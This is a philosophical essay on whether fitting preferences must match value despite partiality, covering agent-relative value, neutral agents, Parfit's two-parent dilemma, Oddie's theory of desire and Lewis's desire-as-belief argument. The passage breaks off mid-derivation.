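Michael Smith (2009) keeps the tie between betterness and fitting preference but denies that betterness is the same for everyone. He argues that there is only one kind of value and that it is always relative to an agent. Sarah's rescue is better relative to Sam, Steven's is better relative to his sister, and the two are equally good relative to a passer-by. Each person's preferences match value relative to that person, so none of them is making a mistake.

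Being better relative to Sam is different from being better for Sam. If a father can save his daughter only by drowning himself, the outcome in which she lives and he dies may be better relative to him, though it is hardly better for him.

The idea appeals especially to consequentialists, who hold that people should always bring about the best available outcome. Their critics reply that parents have special obligations to their own children. A consequentialist can accept these obligations if outcomes have different values relative to different parents. Some consequentialists, such as Douglas Portmore, accept both this relative value and value simpliciter, whereas Smith replaces value simpliciter with relative value.

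Mark Schroeder has questioned whether agent-relative value is intelligible. We understand what it is for something to be good, or good for someone, or good in someone's opinion, but "good relative to Sam" is supposed to be none of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman is among several others who say that they have no independent grasp of it. (In 2011 Zimmerman criticised a number of replies to the partiality problem and offered one of his own, but the encyclopedia reports that no reply has gained wide acceptance.)

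Defenders of agent-relative value answer with the fitting-attitude theory itself. They say an outcome is better relative to Sam just when it is fitting for Sam to prefer it, or when he has most reason to. This definition makes "better relative to Sam" intelligible. But if Olson denies that Sam's preference is fitting, telling him that Sarah's rescue is better relative to Sam won't persuade him, because that only repeats the claim he denies.

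Smith's view also makes the case hard to describe. We began by saying that the two rescues are equally good, and Sam and Steven's sister could agree on this while the boat was on its way. If all betterness is relative, there is no such fact, and they can agree only that each rescue is better relative to one of them. Smith could try to recover the missing fact by asking which rescue is better relative to someone with no connection to either swimmer.

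### The neutral agent

McHugh and Way make this detached person part of the theory. They do so in their 2022 book *Getting Things Right*, in three steps:

- A preference is *idiosyncratically* fitting for someone if it is fitting for that person but not for everyone.
- A person is a *neutral agent* with respect to two things if no preference between them is idiosyncratically fitting for that person.
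- One thing is better than another if and only if it is fitting for a neutral agent to prefer it.

Sam's preference for Sarah's rescue is fitting for him but not for everyone, so he isn't a neutral agent with respect to the two rescues. Steven's sister isn't neutral either. The passer-by is neutral and should be indifferent, so the rescues are equally good, but Sam's preference can still be fitting. On this account, premise 2 is false and premise 1 is true only of neutral agents. Only people who are neutral about a pair of things must all rank them the same way.

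*Value and Idiosyncratic Fitting Attitudes* presents such a solution as broadly analogous to one that theorists who start from reasons already have. These theorists distinguish reasons that apply to everyone from reasons that apply only to some people. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley loathes it, so the dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Likewise, Sarah's friendship with Sam is a reason for Sam to prefer her rescue, but not a reason for everyone to, so these theorists leave it out when they explain what makes one rescue better. McHugh and Way instead leave out idiosyncratically fitting preferences.

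In the 2025 review *Getting Attitudes Right*, Howard argues that the analogy fails. To find out whether Sam's preference is idiosyncratic, we have to check whether it is fitting for other people. But whether Sam is biased doesn't depend on how many people share his bias. Howard imagines a universe that contains only Sam, Sarah and Steven, all of whom are Sarah's friends (Sarah is a friend to herself). It is fitting for each of them to prefer her rescue, so nobody's preference is idiosyncratic and all three count as neutral. It follows that Sarah's rescue is better than Steven's, merely because the universe contains nobody who isn't her friend.

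McHugh and Way could reply that there might have been other people who weren't Sarah's friends, and that a preference is idiosyncratic unless it would be fitting for every possible person. Howard therefore supposes that Sarah is so charismatic that nobody could fail to be her friend, and that she couldn't have been otherwise. Every possible person would then fittingly prefer her rescue. Some people who heard the case from Howard began to think that her rescue really was better. Howard answers that ordinary charisma doesn't make a life more worth saving, so it would be odd if extraordinary charisma did.

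The second example is far-fetched, and it is not obvious that anyone could necessarily be everybody's friend, since friendship takes time and many people will never meet her. But Howard's point doesn't depend on the example. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel explained impartiality by what a person disregards. For Williams, the mere fact that "it's me" who gains or loses can't be a moral reason. Impartiality in this sense doesn't depend on how many people share the preference.

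A natural repair is to define a neutral agent in this way too. Köglsperger adopts Ralf Bader's suggestion that we reach the agent-neutral perspective by abstracting from everything particular to our own. Sam can do this while remaining Sarah's friend, even if everyone else is her friend as well. But we then have to specify what he should ignore, and why that includes his friendship with Sarah but not her pain or the years she would lose. If the only explanation is that pain and lost years affect how good her rescue is and his friendship doesn't, we have used betterness to define the neutral agent, and can't go on to explain betterness by what a neutral agent should prefer. Perhaps the theorist can say that Sam should ignore whatever he could express only with words like "my". That rule is not circular, but it needs some care, since a passer-by could describe the same friendship without using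 the word.

McHugh and Way themselves appeal to such words elsewhere. They suggest that it is fitting for Sam to prefer Sarah's rescue in respect of her being, as he would say, "my friend". Her being *Sam's friend* is a different respect, in which the same preference may be fitting for everybody. Howard raises two objections. First, McHugh and Way hold that an attitude is fitting when it gets its object right, and that this doesn't in general depend on what the person knows or how things look from his point of view. But Sarah's being "my friend" is the same feature as her being Sam's friend, seen from Sam's side. Second, they don't explain why thinking of her as "my friend" should make a preference fitting only for Sam. Howard concludes that they need two basic kinds of fittingness, one impartial and the other concerned with those close to us, and this would make the theory less economical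 than its rivals.

Howard thinks that theorists who start from reasons have a better explanation. On their view, a consideration is a reason for someone only if that person can reason from it, and only Sam can reason from the thought "Sarah is *my* friend" where "my" refers to Sam. But this is close to the condition that caused trouble in the case of Nate's surprise party. If Nate has a reason to want to go to the party, people can have reasons that they can't reason from, and Howard's explanation has to be restricted. So it isn't clear that these theorists have the better view, though they do have an answer to a question that McHugh and Way leave open.

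### Accepting that partial preferences are unfitting

An impartialist can avoid all this by accepting the original argument's conclusion that, because the two rescues are equally good, only indifference is fitting and Sam's preference is a mistake. Howard mentions that Olson denies such preferences are fitting, and remarks that this reveals more about Olson than about the principles in dispute.

Impartialists can call Sam's preference unfitting without blaming him for it, since he can't help what he feels, and without wishing that he felt otherwise. Friendship makes people's lives much better, and people who were indifferent between their friends and strangers would have no friends. So it may be a very good thing that most of us have unfitting preferences, just as the woman who cared more about her garden than her own happiness ended up happier. Sam himself would admit that it is no better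 for the boat to reach Sarah. If he learned that he had misheard the names and his friend was safe at home, his preference would vanish, although the value of either rescue would not have changed.

Williams described a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man stops to check that morality permits him to save his wife, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". This doesn't refute the impartialist, who can agree that the man should act without thinking about it. But the impartialist's view also implies that his wife could truly say, after he had rescued her, that his wanting to save her in particular was a kind of error, and this seems harder to accept. If friendship and marriage consist partly in such preferences, people who responded fittingly to everything could have neither. The impartialist would then have to count friendship among the best things in life while holding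 that it depends on mistaken preferences.

*Ethical credentials of partiality* disputes one reason for accepting this cost, which is that only an impartial standpoint seems to do justice to everyone. It argues that an impartial spectator who wanted to maximise welfare might decide to enslave or kill people whose lives were of a "low grade", while an ethics that begins with personal ties can find good reasons to cultivate respect for everyone. This undermines one motive for impartialism but not the view itself, since someone can think that Sam should be indifferent without wanting to maximise anything.

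Whether Sam is making a mistake seems to depend on what a preference is. Anyone can fittingly admire what is admirable, but shame is fitting only for someone on whom the shameful thing reflects badly. If preferring something is just ranking it higher in value, preference is like admiration, and the impartialist is right that Sam's friendship is irrelevant. But Sam cares more about Sarah's rescue without ranking it higher in value, and whether caring is fitting may depend, as with shame, on who one is. An impartialist who wants to condemn this attitude too must show that only value determines whether caring is fitting, and the premises of the original argument don't show that.

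### Two parents and two children

Even if partial preferences are fitting, we might worry about what happens if everyone acts on them. In chapter 4 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes parents whose children end up worse off because every parent gives priority to his or her own.

Suppose Ann and Ben have one child each. Each child is about to suffer both a lesser harm and a greater harm, which we can count as 4 and 6. Each parent has time either to save their own child from the lesser harm or the other's child from the greater one. The parents can't communicate. The table shows how much harm each child suffers.

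| | Ben protects his own child | Ben protects Ann's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ann protects her own child | Ann's 6, Ben's 6 | Ann's 0, Ben's 10 |
| Ann protects Ben's child | Ann's 10, Ben's 0 | Ann's 4, Ben's 4 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann's child suffers 4 less if she protects her own child. Suppose she counts harm to her child twice as heavily as harm to Ben's. If Ben protects his own child, the weighted harm is 2 × 6 + 6 = 18 when Ann protects hers and 2 × 10 + 0 = 20 when she protects his. If Ben protects Ann's child, it is 2 × 0 + 10 = 10 when she also protects her child and 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 when she protects his. Either way, she prefers the result of protecting her own. Ben reasons the same way, so each child suffers 6. If each parent had protected the other's child, each child would have suffered only 4.

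Milder partiality would have avoided this. Ann prevents a harm of 4 by protecting her own child and a harm of 6 by protecting Ben's. She protects her own only if she gives her child more than 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times the weight she gives Ben's. At a weight of 1.25 she would protect Ben's child, because 1.25 × 4 = 5 is less than 6. But the problem would return if the lesser harm were 5, because 1.25 × 5 = 6.25 is more than 6. Two parents with any degree of partiality, however slight, will face this dilemma for some harms.

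Parfit was criticizing common-sense morality, under which parents should give priority to their own children. If Ann and Ben both follow it in this case, they both do worse at achieving the aims it gives them. He concluded that it should be revised so that parents in this position each protect the other's child, at least if the other parent will do the same.

This is a serious objection to a rule for action, but it isn't clear that Ann and Ben have the wrong preferences. Both prefer the outcome in which each child suffers 4 to the one in which each suffers 6, since the weighted harm is 12 in the first and 18 in the second. They rank the outcomes correctly but end up with the worse one because each has to act separately. If they could make a binding promise to protect each other's child, their partial preferences would lead both to make it.

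An impartialist may reply that people who rank outcomes the same way never face this problem. If Ann and Ben both wanted only to minimise the total harm, each would protect the other's child, since preventing 6 is better than preventing 4. This is an advantage of having impartial preferences, but like the demon's offer, it concerns the effects of having a preference and doesn't show that the outcomes merit that preference.

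The dilemma is a bigger problem for those who tie action closely to fitting preference. Some defenders of agent-relative value claim that people ought to bring about whichever outcome they ought to prefer. If Ann and Ben are right to give their own children double weight, then under this rule each ought to protect his or her own child, and together they bring about an outcome that is worse relative to both of them. Anyone who accepts the rule must accept this result or deny that so much partiality was fitting.

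## Preferences as appearances of value from a standpoint

Oddie thinks that to prefer one thing to another is for the first to seem better. He denies that this makes Sam's preference for Sarah's rescue a mistake, because how good things should seem depends on where one stands, just as how large they should look does. He separately proposes that people whose preferences seem opposed often want the same thing.

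### Desire as a kind of perception

In *Desire and the Good*, Oddie (2017) argues that desires are "essentially evaluative". When someone wants an ice cream, eating it appears good to her, and when she prefers the opera to dinner, the opera appears better. These appearances are not beliefs, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who believes it is straight. A woman with depression may believe that an evening with friends would be good even though nothing about it appeals to her.

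One argument for the view starts from how we talk. "The opera is good, but I have no desire to hear it" sounds strange, but "The opera is good, but he has no desire to hear it" does not. Chappell (2007), in a review that shares the title of Oddie's 2005 book, *Value, Reality and Desire*, sets out Oddie's explanation. We normally judge things to be good because we have experienced their goodness, and Oddie thinks that this experience is desire. Someone who makes the judgement without the desire is like someone who calls a rose red but adds that it doesn't look red to her. She may be right, and a friend may have told her, but we want to know how she found out.

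If a preference is an appearance of value, it can be accurate or inaccurate, and Oddie proposes that it is fitting when it is accurate. On this proposal, it is unfitting to admire the demon who demands admiration, because to admire him is for him to seem admirable, and he isn't. The proposal can also accommodate Bykvist's world of happy egrets without agents or believers, because a state of affairs can seem good to someone who knows that it doesn't obtain.

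Some desires are hard to describe as appearances of value. Chappell's counterexamples are Iago, who sees another man's goodness and hates him for it, and Milton's Satan, who makes evil his good. Oddie replies that Satan can want what he believes to be evil, but not what he experiences as evil, unless he is in conflict with himself. Chappell finds this awkward and suggests the weaker claim that desiring something is *typically* experiencing it as good. But if some desires aren't appearances of value, accuracy can't determine whether they are fitting. Oddie would then need another standard for them, especially since Satan's desires are among those we most want to criticise.

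### Near things loom larger

Suppose two balls are the same size, and Dom is closer to one while Eric is closer to the other. Oddie thinks that each ball looks larger to the person near it, and that neither person is misperceiving, since that is how the balls should look from there. People with good eyesight therefore need not agree about which of two things looks larger. Distance can hide even an enormous difference in size. The sun is about four hundred times as wide as the moon, yet the moon covers it completely in a total eclipse.

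If desires are appearances, we should expect something similar of them. Oddie imagines that your daughter and a stranger are both in extreme pain. The two pains feel exactly alike and are equally bad, and only one dose of morphine is left. You want the stranger's pain to stop too, but you prefer that your daughter gets the dose. Oddie thinks this preference is fitting even if you don't believe that her pain is worse. Her pain is closer to you in what he calls value space, so it looms larger.

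The same applies to Erin. Suppose a grassland in Colorado is exactly as valuable as her Wetlands. Rabinowicz's model of permissible rankings requires her to be indifferent between them, but if closeness matters, she may fittingly prefer the Wetlands.

Oddie argues that if closeness can settle a tie, it should also be able to outweigh a very small difference in value. It would be an inexplicable discontinuity if closeness could settle exact ties but everyone had to prefer whatever was even slightly better. Suppose the Wetlands and the Grasslands both have a value of 10, and it is fitting for Erin to prefer the Wetlands. It is hard to believe that she should change her mind if the value of the Grasslands rises to 10.01.

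This is too quick, because tie-breakers often work this way. If two runners finish together, the organisers may toss a coin for the trophy, but they won't toss one if somebody wins by a hundredth of a second. The strength of the preference in the morphine case gives Oddie a better argument. A coin toss matters only when there is a tie, whereas the father cares a great deal that his daughter gets the dose. If it is fitting for him to care that much when the pains are equal, it would be strange if he had to want the stranger to get the dose as soon as the stranger's pain became slightly worse.

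### Measuring the distance

How much closeness should affect our preferences presumably depends on how close things are, but it isn't clear what we would be measuring. With a tree, we can measure our distance from it with a tape measure. The angle a distant tree takes up in our view is roughly proportional to its height divided by its distance, so we can work out how large it should look from anywhere.

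Suppose value worked in the same way and we could add up the results. Relieving each person's pain has a value of 10, your daughter is at a distance of 1, and every stranger is at a distance of 4. Her relief then appears to have a value of 10, and each stranger's a value of 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. You should prefer her relief to that of three strangers (7.5 in all) but not to that of five (12.5). If strangers were at a distance of 40, you should prefer her relief to that of thirty-nine of them. The comparison with vision doesn't establish which distance is right.

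If we measured distance by how much a person cares, any degree of partiality would be fitting. A man who cared nothing for foreigners would be very far from them, so it would be fitting for their pain to hardly register with him. It seems better to measure distance by real connections, such as Erin's long history with the egrets, which exist whatever she feels about them. But people have countless connections to one another, and a racist can point to real ties of ancestry. To exclude those ties, a theorist has to decide which connections justify partiality, and might then not need the notion of distance at all.

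Distance in time raises a similar doubt. Next month's toothache seems less bad than today's, but few people think it fitting to prefer a terrible toothache next month to a mild one now. We treat this effect of perspective as a distortion that a sensible person corrects. Oddie needs to explain why closeness in affection is different.

### Does the nearer tree look larger?

Vision may not work as Oddie's comparison requires. A friend who walks away from us doesn't seem to shrink, an effect psychologists call size constancy. In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described two trees of the same height beside a road, one a hundred yards away and the other two hundred. The nearer tree takes up more of the visual field, but we see them as equally tall. Similarly, if Dom's eyes are working well, the two balls may look to him the same size but at different distances.

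By analogy, a father with accurate desires would find the two pains equally bad, but one closer to him. This gives him no reason to prefer that his daughter gets the dose. So Oddie has to rely on the fact that the nearer tree fills more of the view. But seeing a tree fill more of the view is not the same as seeing it as taller. If closeness only makes the daughter's pain more prominent, her father's preference doesn't represent her relief as better. The preference may still be fitting, but it isn't the appearance of betterness that Oddie took preferences to be.

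His best answer is that we always perceive things as they stand in relation to us. The father's preference would then represent his daughter's relief as better *from here*, and it would be accurate if her relief really stood in that relation to him. This is close to Smith's view that her relief is better relative to him, but it is easier to understand. Critics of agent-relative value say they have no independent grasp of it, but we understand how a tree can take up more of the view from the gate than from the house, because this depends only on the tree's height and distance. If value from a standpoint likewise depends only on value simpliciter and distance, we can understand it once we know what the distance is.

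Premise 1 of the original argument then holds only for people who are equally distant from the things compared. One outcome is better than another when such a person should prefer it. This person resembles McHugh and Way's neutral agent, but the account avoids Howard's objection about Sarah, the woman whom nobody could fail to befriend. Even if everyone were closer to Sarah than to Steven, we could correct for the difference in distance, but only if we could measure it. Astronomers make a similar correction when they calculate the size of the sun.

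We also correct for perspective before we act. Someone who wants the larger of two apples doesn't pick the smaller one just because it is nearer and fills more of her view. By the same reasoning, a father who knows that the pains are equally bad should allow for his closeness to his daughter and perhaps toss a coin to decide who gets the morphine. The comparison with vision therefore doesn't support Oddie's view that if it is fitting for Erin to prefer the Wetlands, it is also fitting for her to be more motivated to save them, and that we can't fittingly criticise her for acting on this.

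Hazlett (2020), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, is sympathetic to the idea that we desire things "under the guise of the good", but points out that partial attitudes, such as each person's special concern for himself, don't correspond to what is absolutely good. He proposes that these attitudes are a kind of illusion. A father's preference might persist without any false belief on his part, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. This proposal has the advantage of needing no value space. But illusions are inaccurate, so by Oddie's standard the father's preference would be unfitting, and his partiality would therefore be no objection to the isomorphism thesis.

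### Going round in a circle

If to desire something is to think it good, then a theory that explains goodness by fitting desire seems circular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It doesn't help to replace the thought with an appearance. Oddie's claims fit together like this:

1. *X* is good if and only if it is fitting to desire *X*.
2. To desire *X* is for *X* to appear good.
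3. An appearance is fitting if and only if it is accurate.
4. The appearance that *X* is good is accurate if and only if *X* is good.

Together they imply that *X* is good if and only if *X* is good. Some circular accounts are more informative than this. The claim that red things are those that look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight uses the word "red" twice, but it also specifies the observers and the light. Oddie specifies only that the appearance is accurate, and to know whether it is, we must already know whether *X* is good.

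Oddie accepts that his account doesn't reduce value to anything else. He keeps the correlation between value and fitting attitudes but doesn't use it to explain value. This is a large concession, because an objective theorist can accept the correlation too. His account also loses the simplicity that made fitting-attitude theories attractive, because the admirable, the lovable and the shameful must each already exist for our attitudes to represent.

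A theorist could try to escape the circle by changing what desires represent. *Desiring Under the Proper Guise* (Milona and Schroeder) discusses the broader thesis that every desire involves an appearance or judgement that something has an important normative property, which need not be goodness. If Erin's desire represents saving the Wetlands as something she has reason to do, we can call the desire accurate without mentioning goodness. But then reasons explain why saving the Wetlands is good, and it isn't clear what the desire adds to the explanation.

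The circle does no damage to Oddie's case against matching preferences, which needs only the correlation.

### Wanting to have a property

Oddie's other proposal, which needs no value space, adopts David Lewis's 1979 suggestion that we want properties. Philosophers usually assume instead that preferences rank states of affairs, such as the takahe's surviving. In Oddie's example, Oliver and Orlando are rivals for an Olympic skiing medal. Oliver says he wants to win the gold, and Orlando says "So do I!" They seem to want the same thing. Each wants to have the property of winning the gold, but there is no state of affairs that both want, because if Oliver wins, Orlando loses.

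A property is *local* if some individuals can have it while others lack it, as with winning the gold. It is *global* if everyone has it or nobody does. For every state of affairs *S*, Oddie defines a global property P(*S*):

- *X* has P(*S*) if and only if *S* obtains.

*X* doesn't appear in the condition on the right, so it doesn't matter who *X* is. If the takahe survives, then Erin, Tammy and everyone else have the property of being such that the takahe survives. Wanting the takahe to survive is wanting to have this property, so Oddie can still account for desires about the state of the world.

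Local properties also specify a person's place in the world. If you learn that somebody will play Bach's Goldberg Variations to an audience, you don't know whether you will be playing, listening or doing something else. Schwarz, in *Centred propositions and agent-relative value*, asks how the state of affairs in which Alice dances with Bob could be right relative to Alice but wrong relative to Bob. Oddie's distinction suggests an answer. Although there is only one dance, Alice's property of dancing with Bob is different from Bob's property of dancing with Alice, and the two may differ in value.

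The distinction also offers an alternative to agent-relative value. In *Neutral and Relative Value*, Cullity (2015) imagines that his daughter and your son compete for a job and his daughter gets it. A defender of agent-relative value can say that the result is better relative to him than relative to you. On Oddie's proposal, both parents may rank the property of having one's own child get the job above that of having someone else's child get it. They then agree about the value of these properties, but only Cullity has the better one.

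To rank properties, Oddie returns to the theory that richer things are more valuable. He takes it from Chris Kelly, and Leibniz and Robert Nozick held versions of it. An amoeba unites more complexity than a disorderly heap of stones, and a human being more than an amoeba. States of affairs owe their richness to their structure, and two states can share a structure, so the structure is itself a property. Oddie concludes that properties can be rich too. A skilful pianist is tied more closely to the Goldberg Variations than someone who only listens, so playing them well is a richer property than hearing them. (Oddie suspects that richness is only one kind of goodness. His argument could probably use any theory on which it is valuable to be closely involved with good things.)

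He then ranks four properties that bear on Erin's choice. The order below is his, and the numbers only illustrate it.

| Property | Kind | Who could have it | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the Wetlands oneself, after long involvement with them | Local | Erin | 9 |
| Helping to preserve the takahe with one's earnings | Local | Erin or Tammy | 8 |
| Being such that someone preserves the takahe | Global | Everyone | 7 |
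| Being such that someone preserves the Wetlands | Global | Everyone | 4 |

The takahe's survival is richer than the Wetlands' preservation by 3. But Erin's own work adds 5 to the richness of the Wetlands' preservation, because it ties her to a place where she has a long history. Sending money to New Zealand adds only 1 to the richness of the takahe's survival. She may therefore fittingly prefer to stay and work for the Wetlands. If the takahe's survival had a richness of 12, donating would bring the total to 13, and it would be fitting for her to prefer donating.

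Tammy never lived among the egrets, so she can't have the property at the top of the table, and she isn't ranking it lower when she sends money to help the takahe. She also has no aptitude for fieldwork, so she may be unable to preserve the takahe directly. She and Erin can agree about the value of all these properties and still lead very different lives.

Oddie's proposal thus keeps the isomorphism thesis. Fitting preferences still match value and are the same for everyone, but they rank properties as well as states of affairs.

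This defends what Erin does, but not her original preference for the Wetlands' survival over that of the takahe's habitat. Both are states of the world, and the takahe's survival ranks higher among the corresponding global properties. Oddie allows for this by describing an Erin who prefers the takahe's survival as a state of the world but still prefers to work for the Wetlands.

Sam is a harder case because he is only watching. We could say that he wants to be such that his friend is rescued, and that Steven's sister wants to be such that her brother is rescued. Perhaps these properties are rich because friends and brothers are part of a rich life. But Sam wants Sarah rescued for her own sake, so it seems wrong to appeal to the richness of his own life. That richness is closer to what is good for Sam than to value simpliciter.

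### Two planets and an asteroid

Oddie's last example is meant to show why anyone should prefer richer things at all. An asteroid is heading for two inhabited planets, and nobody knows which one it will destroy. You and your family live on one, and the other, Twin Planet, is slightly richer. If your preferences had to follow the richness of states of affairs, you should hope that the asteroid hits your planet.

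It is much easier to believe that you should prefer richer properties. Surviving along with the people you love is a far richer property than being reduced to rubble with them. You and your counterpart on Twin Planet should both prefer surviving, and those preferences match both each other and value.

But you also have preferences about global properties. The outcome in which Twin Planet survives is slightly richer globally than the one in which your planet does, so you should prefer it. You therefore can't get everything you fittingly prefer, whereas your counterpart can. Oddie doesn't think this defeats the view, because on almost any theory some good things exclude others. You must choose between a vast loss of local richness and a tiny loss of global richness, and he thinks it is not totally irrational to prefer the tiny loss.

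Suppose, for example, that a planet has a richness of 50 if it survives and 0 if it is rubble. The world has a richness of 100 if only your planet survives and 101 if only Twin Planet does. Suppose also that we can add local and global richness.

| Combination | Local | Global | Total | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving, with Twin Planet intact | 50 | 101 | 151 | Your counterpart |
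| Surviving, with your planet intact | 50 | 100 | 150 | You |
| Being rubble, with Twin Planet intact | 0 | 101 | 101 | You |
| Being rubble, with your planet intact | 0 | 100 | 100 | Your counterpart |

You should hope that your planet survives, since 150 is more than 101, and your counterpart should hope that Twin Planet does, since 151 is more than 100. You can both accept the whole ranking because you are comparing different rows. Your partiality has a limit, though. If Twin Planet were richer by 60 instead of 1, the third row would total 160, and you should hope that the asteroid hit your planet.

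In the everyday sense, you and your counterpart have opposite preferences, because each of you wants the asteroid to hit the other's planet. Oddie can say you agree only because he describes each outcome from the position of someone in it. This may satisfy a critic who found it incredible that everyone should hope for the same thing, but it won't satisfy a defender of the isomorphism thesis who thought people with fitting preferences would all hope for the better outcome.

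### Combining the replies

Oddie thinks a fitting-attitude theorist may need more than one of his replies. Permissible rankings combine well with treating properties as the bearers of value. A property's richness depends on both its unity and its complexity, and if there are several acceptable ways to weigh these, there may be several permissible rankings of properties. Standpoints and properties can also be combined. Even if, for Erin, preserving the Wetlands herself is not a richer property than helping the takahe, it may still appear more valuable to her because the Wetlands are closer to her.

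But Oddie doesn't think we can combine permissible rankings with standpoints. Rabinowicz's model requires everyone to be indifferent between equally good things, while a standpoint may require Erin to prefer one of them. A theorist could avoid the conflict by giving each standpoint its own set of permissible rankings. Some preferences would then be permissible for Erin but not for someone without her history, so the theorist would have to give up premise 2, which Rabinowicz's model keeps.

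## Preferring under uncertainty: actual value, expected value and belief

Erin knew that the developers would destroy the Wetlands, and Sam knew what would happen to whichever swimmer the boat didn't reach. People usually know much less than this, and their evidence can point away from what is actually best. The standard example is Frank Jackson's, which has the same structure as an earlier case of Donald Regan's. A doctor can give one of three drugs to a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but nobody knows which.

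Suppose relief is worth 60, a complete cure 100 and death −400. Drug A is certain to bring relief, so its value is 60. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−400) = −150. It seems clearly fitting for the doctor to prefer giving A. But A is certainly not the best drug, because whichever of B and C is the cure would be worth 40 more.

This seems to conflict with premise 1 of the original argument, that one thing is better than another exactly when it is fitting to prefer it. If B is in fact the cure, then giving B is better than giving A, and premise 1 implies that it is fitting for the doctor to prefer giving B. But given her evidence, that preference would be reckless. If her probability that B is the cure is *p*, the expected value of giving B is 100*p* − 400(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 400, which is more than 60 only if *p* is above 0.92.

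### Ranking outcomes and ranking acts

A defender of the isomorphism thesis can reply that the doctor's preferences among outcomes match their value. She prefers a cure to relief, and relief to death. Her preference for A over B is between acts, and she would drop it if she knew which drug was the cure. A test that told her would let her gain 100 instead of 60, so it is worth up to 40 to her.

But, as with the opera lover's ticket, getting the outcomes in the right order isn't enough. Suppose the wrong drug wouldn't kill the patient but would give him slightly less relief than A, so that the wrong drug is worth 50. The order of the three outcomes stays the same, but B and C now each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, so the doctor should prefer either of them to A.

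The reply also requires giving up premise 2 for acts. If a colleague has read the label and knows that B is the cure, it is fitting for him to prefer that the patient gets B, while it is fitting for the doctor to prefer A. So the thesis must be about outcomes, or about people who share the same evidence.

Restricting the requirement that fitting preferences match actual value to outcomes leaves out most preferences, because almost everything people have preferences about can turn out in more than one way. If the Wetlands survive, the egrets might flourish, or a disease might kill them all the following spring. Only a completely specific outcome leaves nothing to chance, and nobody has ever compared two of those. People can also be uncertain about value itself. Erin and Tammy might know every fact about the two habitats and still not be sure which is richer.

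Still, the difference between acts and outcomes can explain some behaviour that looks partial. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, defends favouring friends and family on the ground that people can better predict what will help those they know well. Something similar might be true of Erin. Suppose the takahe's habitat is worth 12 and the Wetlands 10, but she has a 50 per cent chance of saving the Wetlands by campaigning and a 30 per cent chance of saving the habitat by sending money. Campaigning has an expected value of 5 and donating 3.6, so even an impartial Erin should choose campaigning. This doesn't help Sam, who is no more certain about what the boat would do for Sarah than about what it would do for Steven.

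### Objective and perspectival fittingness

Another response is to distinguish two meanings of "fitting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that fittingness may be objective, if any fact can bear on it, or perspectival, if only facts within a person's reach can. Which meaning applies may depend on the attitude. Someone can be blameworthy without anybody knowing it, so the fittingness of blame seems objective. Whether a claim is credible, however, seems to depend on one's evidence.

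If the fittingness of preference is objective, it is fitting for the doctor to prefer B, because B will in fact cure the patient. Premise 1 is then safe, and we can excuse her preference for A as the result of ignorance. Her ignorance is unusual, though, because she knows in advance that there is a better drug than the one she most wants to give, whereas people normally find out later that a preference was mistaken. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the best available estimate can be one we know is wrong. For example, if we have to estimate the roll of a die and want to keep the average squared error as small as possible, we should say 3.5, although the die will never show that number.

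If fittingness is perspectival, the doctor's preference for A is fitting, and premise 1 then implies that A is better than B. It is hard to believe that "better" means this. The doctor wonders which drug is best for her patient, but she would already know if the best drug were the one with the highest expected value on her evidence. If she asked her colleague, he would tell her to give B, even though her evidence favours A.

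A fitting-attitude theorist can use both notions and explain one by the other. The most natural way is to say that outcomes merit preference objectively, and that the strength of the preference they merit determines their value. It is then perspectivally fitting to prefer the act with the highest expected value. This requires more than premise 1, since a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine expected values unless it includes how much better one outcome is than another. Philosophers disagree similarly about right action. Jackson ties it to the value an agent expects, and Peter Menzies and Oddie opposed him in 1992.

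### Wanting what one believes to be good

When people are unsure what is good, they might let their desires follow their beliefs about it. Lewis (1988), in *Desire as belief*, examined a simple version of this idea and argued that it leads to contradiction. He was defending the Humean view that desires move us, while beliefs only guide us in satisfying them. His opponent gives an example in which your department must choose between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. You would much rather have Neiss as a colleague, but you vote for Meane because you believe it would be good if he got the job.

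Let *A* be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and let Å be the proposition that his getting it would be good. On a scale from 0 to 1, *C* measures how confident you are that a proposition is true, and *V* measures how strongly you desire it to be true. According to "desire as belief", *V*(*A*) = *C*(Å) for any rational person. If you are 70 per cent sure that Meane's appointment would be good, you should desire it to degree 0.7.

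This matters to anyone who thinks that our preferences ought to answer to value. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote Oddie's remark from 1994 that Lewis's result, if sound, would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value. (Oddie argued that it wasn't sound.) Lewis gave a simpler proof in 1996, which uses three assumptions:

1. Desire as belief is true of you, both before and after you learn something new.
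2. Learning that *A* is true doesn't change how strongly you desire *A*. This is known as Invariance.
3. When you learn *E*, your new confidence in any proposition *p* is your old confidence in *p* given *E*, which is *C*(*p* | *E*) = *C*(*p* and *E*) ÷ *C*(*E*). This is conditionalisation.

Suppose you learn that Meane has got the job. Your confidence that this is good becomes *C*(Å | *A*), and by assumption 1 your desire now has that strength too. By assumption 2 your desire hasn't changed, so *C*(Å | *A*) = *C*(Å). *A* and Å are therefore probabilistically independent, which means that whether Meane gets the job is no evidence about whether it would be good.

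But this independence is easily lost. Let *a* be your confidence in *A* and *g* your confidence in Å, with both strictly between 0 and 1. A colleague you trust completely tells you that the committee will turn Meane down only if he would have been a good choice. You have now learned "*A* or Å", which means that Meane will get the job or it would be good if he did (or both).

Before the colleague spoke, independence meant that your confidence in neither *A* nor Å being true was (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*), which is more than 0. So your confidence in "*A* or Å" was *k* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*), which is less than 1. We can now work out two new numbers:

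- Your new confidence in Å is *C*(Å) ÷ *k* = *g* ÷ *k*, which is greater than *g*.
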